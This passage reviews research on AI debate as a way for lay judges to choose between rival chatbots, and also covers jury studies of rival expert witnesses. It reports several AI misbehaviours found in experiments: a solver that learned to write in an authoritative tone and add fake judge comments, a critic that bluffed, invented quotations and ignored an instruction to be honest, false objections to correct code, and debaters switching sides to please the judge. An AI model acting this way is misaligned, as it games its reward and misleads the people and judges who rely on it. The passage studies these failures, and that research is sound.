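As the first section noted, random answering alone would have produced more than half of the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Balancing beliefs doesn't fully explain the low start, because the other four conditions had a broadly similar mix of people and began between 50 and 52 percent. The debate group was probably also unlucky, and an unlucky group tends to improve when it answers again. Because the group had only 92 people, the true final rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 67 percent.

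The debate did more than make people switch answers at random, though. Of the 54 participants who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) abandoned it.

Adding the two discussion groups to the debate group gives a better estimate of the benefit, because their members also read a debate and answered the same question again before any discussion. Of the 324 people in the combined group, 48.5 percent were right at first and 58.6 percent were right after reading the debate. Random answering can't account for the rise, because the group started near 50 percent. The gain of ten points is smaller than the paper's headline result of sixteen, but it is based on more than three times as many people.

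It is less clear that debate beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues report that accuracy rose reliably in the debate group and not in the consultancy group, but they report no direct test of the difference for human arbiters. After the sessions, the debate group scored about nine points higher. With groups of 92 and 80 people, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in four. The debate group also improved by 19 points more than the consultancy group, but it had started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

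For people, the paper directly compares only the two kinds of debate. Participants who answered a different question afterwards did almost exactly as well as those who answered the same one, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carried over to related questions. The data are not enough to establish this, because the margin of error on the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and the 58.4 percent accuracy on the different question was not reliably above chance.

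A false general belief was hard to overcome. Among people who held one, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent after a debate, compared with a rise from 62 to 70 percent among people with a true general belief, but it didn't exceed 48 percent in any condition. If the bakery owner is convinced that small businesses can always get out of long contracts, a debate may weaken that belief and still leave her more likely than not to choose the wrong side.

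### Votes, discussion and confidence

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 45 of the 72 groups. When the researchers gave more weight to more confident participants, 47 groups were right, or 65.3 percent, the highest figure in the paper.

Majority voting explains most of this. If three people are each right 58.6 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 63 percent of the time. When members are right less than half the time, voting makes the group less accurate than they are individually. This helps explain why the groups started at only 43 to 46 percent and why their 19-point gain looks so large.

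Pooling verdicts improved accuracy much more in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. They combined up to six verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, and raised accuracy from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Their arbiters were more accurate individually, and each had read a different debate on the question. If the honest side argued badly in one debate, it might have found the decisive quotation in another. Someone who can't assemble a panel might get some of the same benefit by having the two systems debate the question again from the beginning, though neither experiment tested this.

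Discussion did not help. In the human groups, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator and, unlike most jurors, didn't have to agree. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 percent before to 62.2 percent after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Participants who talked with two AI systems, each arguing for one of the statements, improved their accuracy by three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

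Confident verdicts were right more often, but the size of the difference varied between experiments. Khan and colleagues' arbiters gave 65 percent of their verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those verdicts were right. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 increased this to only 75 percent and left little more than a quarter of the verdicts. The bakery owner shouldn't assume she is right because she feels nearly certain if she has read only unsupported claims.

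A judge's confidence would be an even poorer guide to her accuracy after a consultancy, in which she talks to only one system, than after a debate. In the consultancies that Carro and colleagues ran, average confidence rose by 16 points, more than in any of their debates, while accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues scored confidence by its average squared distance from the truth, so lower is better and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than always answering "50 percent", and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

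### Why the results differ

The table below sets the main results side by side. In the last two rows, "without help" means the debate group's own accuracy beforehand.

| Experiment | Who argued | Support for their claims | Judgements (debate / consultancy) | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Certified quotations from a hidden story | 154 / 96 | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
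| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Certified quotations from a hidden story | 87 / 76 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Certified quotations from a hidden story | 953 in total | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited documents | 448 / 448 | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | None that the arbiter could check | 92 / 80 | 41% | 49% | 58% |

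Accuracy falls as the evidence becomes harder to check. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can show the arbiter verified evidence, because otherwise the wrong side could invent a different story to fit its answer. When they took the quotations away from AI arbiters, accuracy dropped. They didn't repeat this test with people, but 81 percent of the human arbiters who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. But verified quotations aren't enough by themselves, since GPT-4 had them in 2023 and used them so badly that debate brought no advantage.

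The result also depends on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't, which varies between experiments. When only the debaters can read a story, the gap is large but easy to close, because a sentence or two from the text may settle the question. In the newest experiment, the debaters' only advantage was a better general knowledge of science, which they could convey only by assertion. Similarly, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that with AI judges and no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The bakery owner already has the whole contract, so a quotation helps her only if she can see what it implies.

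Prior beliefs probably lower accuracy too, but comparing the studies can't show by how much, because they differed in many other ways, including who judged. Michael and colleagues used practised debaters as judges, and Khan and colleagues used a trained and selected panel. The newest experiment used ordinary members of an online recruitment site, who each judged one debate. The 88 percent accuracy is what capable people can reach after weeks of practice, and a chatbot user with a single dispute to settle is more like the participants in the newest experiment.

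The studies also differ in what they count as success. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by ten points. Seven of those points came from improvement under debate, and the rest came from the harm consultancy did and a small difference in where the groups started. The bakery owner wants to know whether reading the exchange will improve on her first impression, so the relevant figure for her is the seven-point improvement.

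In all of these studies, every question had a right answer. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every careful reader had chosen the same answer and found it unambiguous. Contract disputes aren't filtered this way. Two good lawyers may disagree about the clause in dispute, in which case there is no right side for a debate to reveal.

Experiments with AI arbiters can't fill these gaps, because models and people sometimes respond in opposite ways. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 percent, whereas people with the same belief became more accurate. People were more accurate than AI arbiters on the hidden stories (88 to 76 percent), but on the COVID-19 claims, AI arbiters that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the real people (78.5 to 70.1 percent).

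### Did the debaters accuse each other?

None of these experiments controlled who accused whom, so whatever accusations occurred were the debaters' own idea or a side effect of their instructions.

Carro and colleagues told their debaters to point out flaws in the opponent's arguments and to use persuasive rhetoric, but not to question the opponent's honesty. In the opening round about supersonic aircraft, both debaters attacked only each other's statements. One said the other's claim contradicted the facts. This is an ordinary disagreement about Concorde and gives the arbiter no reason to suspect manipulation.

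Khan and colleagues' instructions come closer to an accusation. They told each debater to say so explicitly, where relevant, if the opponent had offered no direct quotations. The arbiter can check this accusation by looking for green text, which marks quotations, in the opponent's argument, so a debater gains nothing by making it falsely. In one early trial, the researchers also encouraged more conflict between the debaters. Accuracy stayed between 86 and 92 percent across all their trials with GPT-4 models, so the extra conflict did no obvious harm. However, each trial used different questions, and this version was tested on only 16.

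In the New York University debates described in the first section, arbiters sometimes believed a false charge that the honest side had lied. Michael and colleagues don't say how often this happened. Neither their list of the causes of wrong verdicts nor the one by Khan and colleagues includes false accusations. If an arbiter chose wrongly because one side had persuaded her that the other was dishonest, the researchers would have had to classify the error under another cause, such as inattentiveness or faulty logic.

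The accuracy figures therefore describe people who mostly heard arguments about the question. Mutual accusations could lower accuracy even if they didn't affect trust, because they leave less room for evidence. Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words a turn, and the most common reason for a wrong verdict was that the honest side had failed to present its best evidence. A side that spends half its turn denying that it is a manipulator has 75 words left for evidence. If it ignores the charge, the arbiter may wonder why. An ordinary conversation has no word limit, but the bakery owner's attention is limited, and the more of it she spends on what A and B write about each other's motives, the less she has for the clause.

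## Can the side that manipulates or accuses falsely win?

The manipulative side wins some disputes it shouldn't, though the effect of manipulation was modest in the main experiment on people. In the detective-story experiment introduced in the first section, Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias in human judgement. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The manipulative side won 174 of 297 debates, or 59 percent, compared with about half if the rewriting had made no difference.

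### What the manipulation did

Participants read a six-turn exchange about the story but not the story itself. In the exchange, each side described the case, accused its suspect and replied to the other. Both sides drew on the same facts and could not invent any, so they manipulated mostly through how they presented their arguments. Some persuaders used more words than they needed, some used technical language for show, some relied on a logical fallacy, and some kept directing the reader back to the facts they had presented first.

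The estimated shifts were 11.1 points for wordiness, 9.2 for returning to the opening facts, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only about 75 people read each kind, and none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own. The wordy arguments also contained an extra reason, so some of their estimated effect may come from ordinary persuasion.

In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. Heel marks in the carpet point to a guest in high heels, but the other suspect, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. One participant chose the colonel because his pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". The side accusing the colonel was the wordy one, and the participant called its argument more persuasive without mentioning its length.

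People were right about 51 percent of the time whether or not the researchers had manipulated the debate. The manipulative side was right in half of the debates, so the effects of manipulation roughly canceled out in the average. The paper's figures imply that people were right about 60 percent of the time when that side accused the real culprit, and about 43 percent when it accused the innocent suspect. If the bakery owner's manipulative system is usually the one that has misread the clause, the 43 percent figure is the better guide to her risk.

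The experiment may overstate what a typical attempt at manipulation achieves. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulative side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated it again. A persuader could also use AI judges to select its arguments, but a chatbot that just happens to use flattery or jargon has not tested its arguments this way.

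The opponent also had no chance to expose the manipulation. The researchers rewrote only one side's turns, so the other side's replies still answered the original versions, which the reader never saw. Nobody pointed out the padding or the fallacy, so this experiment shows only what happens without the safeguard in the original debate proposal. The debaters accused characters in the story but never each other.

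### Noticing manipulation

After the verdict, participants answered questions about biased arguing in the debate. In the manipulated debates, 55 percent reported some, compared with 49 percent in the debates that the researchers had left alone. These reports weren't necessarily mistakes, because advocates who argue for a fixed side may naturally seem biased. But if about half of readers already suspect bias, a false accusation of manipulation may easily persuade them.

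Only 30 percent correctly identified the manipulative side, and 11 percent identified the technique. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Recognizing the manipulation may have protected them. However, they answered these questions after giving their verdict, and people who had just rejected a side had a reason to call it biased.

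Recognising the manipulative side also didn't make people more accurate. Those who identified it were right 52 percent of the time, and those who didn't were right 51 percent of the time. The manipulative side was right in half of the debates, so discounting it lost about as many correct verdicts as it gained.

Even participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Experience judging debates and familiarity with the technique didn't protect people from it either. Those who said they knew detective puzzles well were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who didn't, but with so many comparisons, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

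People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for people who gave other reasons. But most of them had read one of the two easier stories. People who cited physical evidence also sided with the manipulative debater as often as anyone else. In the necklace story, one of the easier two, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. In the other easier story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

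### Speaking first or last

Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker and describe the speaking order as balanced. But the correct side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the order was balanced only across stories.

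Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72 and 66 percent in the first pair of stories and 51 and 29 percent in the second. Accuracy could have dropped this way even if order made no difference, if the second pair was harder to judge. This problem doesn't affect the main result, because the researchers manipulated each side equally often in every story.

An experiment with an AI judge found the opposite. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. That speaker sees the opponent's latest argument before replying and has the last word.

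The second speaker in the detective debates also had the last word and, if anything, did worse. The two experiments used different judges, questions and formats, so they can't show which position is better. When the bakery owner shows each system the other's answer, one of them will always have replied last, and she has no good basis for correcting for that.

### Critics that object to correct answers

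None of these experiments deliberately included a false accusation of manipulation. The closest equivalent involving machines is a false objection, in which a critic claims that a correct answer has a fault. This accusation can be checked, and it is about the work rather than the other side's motives.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how often this happens. One copy of an AI model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle about patterns in coloured grids. A second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker AI model then judged whether the answer was correct. The critic had little reason to object falsely, because its instructions said that it would lose if it disputed an answer the judge found correct.

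The first and last columns of figures are shares of all debates. The middle column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of the critic's objections that were false.

| Critic and judge | False objections | Objections that were false | Correct answers the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 0.8% | 3% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 1.7% | 8% | 0.8% |
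| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 3.0% | 17% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 3.5% | 15% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 10.7% | 33% | 7.5% |

One of the logic figures is based on only one false objection, and the other on only two. Critics more often made the opposite mistake of approving a wrong answer, which happened in 7 to 20 percent of debates. But one in three of the least capable critic's objections was false.

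Elasky and colleagues don't report how often judges accepted false objections. The last column sets an upper limit, because a judge that accepts a false objection rejects a correct answer. Gemini 3 Flash rejected no correct answers, so it must have dismissed the only false objection in its debates. Qwen3-4B must have dismissed at least three in ten false objections, and may have accepted the rest. In the other two code pairings, the judges could have accepted anywhere from hardly any to nearly all of them. Judges also rejected correct answers for other reasons. In one debate, both sides agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it because of a bug it had made up.

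A false objection seems more likely to work on code than on logic. A critic can misdescribe how a program runs, and the description will look plausible to anyone who doesn't run it. It is harder to falsely claim that a rule is broken when the judge can see several worked examples. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updated a running total, and concluded that the program printed the wrong number. The other side pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same faulty calculation. This was probably an error rather than a bluff, though a judge who didn't do the calculation would have had trouble telling which it was.

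### True objections that judges ignored

Debate raised the judges' scores in three of the five pairings, by 14 to 16 points out of 100 over a one-sided presentation. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In those pairings, another AI model reviewed a selection of the judges' correct verdicts and found that the judges had checked the claims themselves in at least 91 percent of full debates.

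In the other two pairings, debate made no detectable difference, and judges checked less when a critic was present. The rate of checking fell from 82 to 31 percent for gpt-oss-20B and from 67 to 53 percent for Qwen3-4B. These judges tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge rejected the warning, incorrectly stating that the program handled zero separately.

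According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's own summary of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the least capable judges were less likely to check anything and made more mistakes when they did. A judge who doesn't check can reject a true objection as easily as she can accept a false one.

Telling the judge to be suspicious didn't reliably help. The original instructions warned it that a side defending its own program might be biased, and told it to verify everything independently. When the researchers removed these and related passages, Qwen3.5-35B's score on one-sided presentations rose from 69 to 77, apparently because the instructions had led it to reject too many correct answers. With a critic present, the change made almost no difference. Removing the same passages lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

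A right of reply changed few verdicts in the three pairings where debate helped. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Replies affected Qwen3-4B more, reducing the share of debates in which it rejected a correct answer from 11.4 to 7.5 percent but raising the share in which it accepted a wrong one from 11.1 to 14.9 percent. Its overall accuracy hardly changed because these two effects were about equal.

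### Training a critic to win

A critic that gains from winning has a reason to bluff. In the mathematics experiment described in the first section, Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for winning. They trained one Google model to solve problems as Alice and to criticise Alice's solutions as Bob. Bob gained whatever share of the judge's votes Alice lost. They did not train the judge, which was a weaker model.

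When Alice trained without Bob, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Alice learned to write in an authoritative tone and to add fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions included such comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob as an opponent, Alice didn't develop these habits, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain at the peak was small, but her accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob and declined without him. This difference matters more because in most real uses nobody has the correct answers, so nobody can tell when to stop training.

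One version of Bob's instructions told him to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way with either version. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and almost never conceded. The reward for winning had overridden the instruction to be honest. A developer's statement that its system is instructed to be fair is therefore weak evidence that the system is fair if training rewarded it for winning.

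The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. The judge had the solution and could have checked these claims, but it didn't and was easily swayed.

This weakened judge did better when it heard Alice's reply as well as Bob's attack than when it heard the attack alone. It went back to examining the mathematics, its verdicts became more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly reached its level with the ordinary judge. The judge improved even though Alice's replies used emphatic formatting and accusatory language against Bob. Two systems rewarded only for winning had thus begun to attack each other without being told to, much like the bakery owner's. The ordinary judge gained nothing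 from the reply, apparently because it was already reliable enough.

This seems to conflict with the Qwen3-4B result, in which replies did not help overall. That may be because its critic had no training in bluffing, so replies had fewer bluffs to expose. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, and neither tested people.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the debater in Alice's role became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They note that the problems in that experiment were easier and that the model could solve most of them before training. They still expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge by default unless researchers restrain them.

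They also found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more readily than learning mathematics did. They attribute this to a judge having the same weaknesses whatever the question, while each kind of problem requires its own mathematical skills. If this also holds for human approval, a chatbot could become good at persuading small-business owners without becoming much better at reading contracts.

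### Arguments too long to refute

So far, the honest side could in principle find the flaw in a false argument, as Bob could in the prime-number example from the first section. Suppose instead that Alice presents a 200-step argument with one false step, and neither she nor Bob can tell which step it is.

Bob may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still lose. If he has to name the false step and picks one at random, he will be wrong 199 times in 200 and will look like a false accuser. He can truthfully say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the arbiter can't check this, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Alice can make her argument without knowing where the flaw is. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

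In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a response called prover-estimator debate. One side, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true instead of saying which is false. The prover can then challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way.

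If Bob gives each of Alice's 200 steps a 99.5 percent chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is only 37 percent. This gives a reason to doubt her conclusion, though Bob hasn't had to find the mistake. To recover, Alice must show that one of his estimates is wrong, which she can't reliably do if she knows no more about the individual steps than he does.

The method's guarantee depends on stability, which means that very small errors in the estimates must not change the answer. Alice's long chain isn't stable. If each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, her conclusion has an 82 percent chance, but at 99 percent per step it has only a 13 percent chance. Few people could reliably tell 99.9 percent from 99 percent when judging a step. A true conclusion that rests on such a chain could therefore also fail, while one with several independent lines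 of support would be safer.

Elasky and colleagues note that the problem, as the theory describes it, doesn't directly apply to their much simpler debates, so their results don't test the proposed solution. The termination clause is short, but a system could defend its reading of the clause with a long analysis of other clauses, definitions and court decisions. If B can't find an error in that analysis, that is only weak evidence that it is sound.

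### Is it easier to argue for the truth?

Debate can work despite some manipulation if honest arguments are generally easier to make. The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues is one of the few to test whether a model argues better for what it believes. The researchers asked each model 300 moral and political questions five times, and again in different words. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. In the debates that followed, all four models were more persuasive when defending their own view.

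Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also seems to have favored certain positions. When the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, it chose the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. AI models tend to share many moral views, so a debater defending its own belief was probably often defending the judge's as well. The advantage may have come from that agreement rather than from sincerity.

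However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the view of the model that wrote them, it preferred those that went against that view. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence. The researchers suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate, as some human lies are. Because the questions had no correct answers, neither this result nor the previous one shows which kind of argument leads a judge to the truth.

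The models also often abandoned their beliefs and chose the judge's side when the researchers let them pick a side and described the judge as disagreeing with them. They rarely switched without that description. If the bakery owner tells both systems that she hopes to leave the contract, both may argue for what she wants to hear, and any advantage of sincerity may then have no effect.

The evidence that honesty has an advantage is better when answers are objectively right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but during training she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win. The critics in the code and logic debates also objected far more often to wrong answers than to correct ones. Even the least capable critic disputed 63 percent of wrong answers and 16 percent of correct ones, so its objections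 were informative even though a third of them were false.

Knowing the truth is not enough to persuade a judge. In a separate test, the researchers trained one version of Bob to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned this reasonably well. Another version, which they rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too unpredictably for Bob to learn from it. When they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, it continued to believe the errors he invented throughout training.

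The honest side had no advantage with human judges in the detective debates. Participants were right in 37 of the 72 verdicts on debates without any manipulation. The researchers had deliberately made the stories hard by choosing as the second suspect the innocent person whom earlier readers most often thought guilty. The participants also couldn't consult the story to see what each side had left out. People did much better in the debates with verified quotations described in the previous section.

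## How well do jurors judge rival expert witnesses?

Courts have long asked laypeople to choose between experts who contradict each other. Jurors can't settle such a dispute from their own knowledge, since the court hears experts only on subjects jurors don't know enough about. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), also a philosopher, later asked in *Experts* whether a layperson can ever have good reasons to trust one rival expert more than the other.

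Goldman thought it need not be, and listed five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. This list would be hard to apply to the bakery owner's two systems if they had similar training, wrote equally well, and had no record on contracts that she could look up.

### Two chatbots as rival experts

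Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but everyone in the city will know on the day. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has proved her expertise to people who can't follow her calculations. The bakery owner would learn who was right about the clause only by giving notice and waiting to see whether the supplier sued and won. Even if she had a record of earlier answers, they might have come from an older version of the system. Jurors also have trouble using track records, since they can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses' pasts.

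Credentials are a form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that the holder has mastered what they consider basic. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a score on a professional exam or a benchmark. If two systems both score well, their scores give the person judging between them no reason to prefer either.

Knowing the experts' interests can help a layperson choose between them when exactly one has a reason to mislead. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies fund research on their most promising drugs. But Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do if both experts may be biased, or if she doesn't know which of them is. He suspects that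 this is the usual situation, and the bakery owner is probably in it too. If developers trained both systems on human approval, both may lean towards pleasing her, and outsiders have particular trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares. The systems' incentives might still differ if, for example, she told A but not B that she hoped to leave.

That leaves the arguments. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only an expert can assess, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check. When an argument rests on esoteric statements, the bakery owner can't judge it directly, but she might judge it indirectly by how the debate goes. If A rebuts everything B says and B never answers A, she has some reason to think A knows more, even if she can't assess the rebuttals. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because coaching can produce them.

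Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He gives the example of climate change, where both sides appear to have good arguments and replies. Judging the two sides by how well they answer each other is even less useful with chatbots, because either system can produce a fluent rebuttal of anything in seconds. A user can still rely on statements she can check herself, such as a quotation from her contract, but they may not settle the dispute.

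### When a third opinion adds nothing

The bakery owner could also ask a third system, C, and side with the majority. If A and B are equally reliable, each has a 50 percent chance of being right when they disagree. If C is right about 80 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of theirs, its agreement with A raises A's chance to about 80 percent. If C always gives the same answer as A, its agreement leaves A's chance at 50 percent.

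Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule, using a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence that the guru is right. C's agreement with A is also no evidence if C agrees 70 percent of the time whether A is right or wrong. It supports A only if C is more likely to agree when A is right than when A is wrong. If C agrees in 90 percent of the cases where A is right and 60 percent of those where A is wrong, C's agreement multiplies the odds that A is right by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which raises a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent.

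Systems that learned from similar texts by similar methods may share mistakes, so C's support could be much weaker evidence than an independent adviser's, and the bakery owner can't easily find out how much weaker. Levy thinks laypeople have the same difficulty with human experts. Scientists rely on one another all the time, usually for good reasons, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much. People who reject the consensus on climate change exploit this by accusing climate scientists of groupthink. A layperson who wanted to use the consensus as a shortcut must then judge an accusation she can't check.

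Levy concludes that people can use such criteria only to extend their existing trust to new sources. This works well for people who already trust reliable sources, but gives little help to anyone who has no idea whom to trust. Levy's argument is persuasive about independence and debating performance, but people need no special expertise to see that a system has misquoted a contract or that a mechanic's repair has worked.

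### What persuades jurors

Mock-jury experiments, in which people hear an invented case and give a verdict, show which of these kinds of evidence laypeople use. In *Complex scientific testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed participants a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a man's illness. They varied the complexity of the testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on its content.

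Relying on credentials is sensible if they are informative. But the bakery owner has no difference in credentials to go on, so if she can't follow the legal analysis, she may rely on something less informative, such as tone. A system with a weak case could encourage this by making its analysis harder to follow.

More recent work suggests that credentials matter less than the explanation. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three experiments in which a total of 1,853 mock jurors heard an expert explain DNA evidence. The researchers varied the expert's education, gender and hands-on contact with the evidence, but only jurors' satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted how expert they thought the witness was and, through that, their verdicts. No opposing expert testified, so jurors did not have to compare two satisfying explanations.

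Gittings and colleagues point out that people can know an explanation satisfies them without being able to tell whether it is correct. Either of two fluent chatbots could satisfy the bakery owner, at least until she read the other's answer.

### Do jurors notice bad research?

An invented case often has no true verdict, whereas the experiments with mathematics problems had known answers. Researchers therefore usually vary the quality of the research that an expert describes and see whether jurors' ratings or verdicts change with it. This measures how sensitive jurors are to the quality of an argument. A very sensitive juror could still reach a false conclusion, since a careful study can reach a wrong result and a careless one a right result.

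*I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) reports an experiment in which 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse trial. The defence expert described a study he had done on witnesses' memory and suggestibility. Each participant read one of four versions of the study: a sound one, one with no control group, one with a confound (an unintended difference between the groups that could explain the result), or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the outcome. Participants rated the sound study more highly than the one without a control group, but no more highly than the other two flawed versions.

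Legal training doesn't seem to help much. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera describes one of her experiments, in which judges were about as willing to admit flawed research as sound research. In another, 95 percent of lawyers said they would ask the court to exclude the other side's expert, and the quality of the research made no difference. They also questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. If a side objects equally often to good and bad evidence, an arbiter can't use its objections to judge the quality of the evidence.

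A lawyer who cross-examines the other side's expert can draw jurors' attention to flaws in the testimony. According to Kovera, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a missing control group was a problem, but not that a study hadn't measured what it was supposed to measure or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. Jurors may need to understand why a flaw matters before they can take it into account, and a control group is easier to explain than the reliability of a test.

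Jurors may also notice the quality of research without changing their verdicts. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* found that quality had no effect on judgements of guilt. But participants read short case summaries in which the research always favoured innocence, and nobody argued against it. The researchers caution that quality might matter more in a real contest.

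### An expert who attacks the other expert

In the 1993 case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court reasoned that if judges let bad science into a trial, contrary evidence and cross-examination would help protect jurors from it. Levett and Kovera tested this in an experiment published in 2008. Their experiment is the closest courtroom counterpart to a test of warnings about the other side.

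Participants read a trial transcript in which a defence expert described either sound or flawed research. The prosecution either had no expert, called one who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or called one who addressed the methods behind the defence expert's research. If criticism of those methods makes jurors more discerning, it should reduce their trust in flawed research more than in sound research.

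Testimony from an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical but did not help them tell sound research from flawed research. They gave more guilty verdicts when an opposing expert testified, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the opposing expert addressed its methods. In her overview for the Association for Psychological Science, Kovera explains that opposing testimony made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the research, which led them to doubt both experts.

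Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same general scepticism in further studies, including ones based on a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. She also tried several ways to improve the opposing expert's testimony. These showed some promise but needed more testing.

An experiment with 155 mock jurors had more encouraging results. Participants gave more not-guilty verdicts when a defence expert explained the limitations of another expert's invalid testimony about hair comparison. But all of them heard invalid testimony, so the result could reflect general doubt as easily as a better ability to tell valid testimony from invalid.

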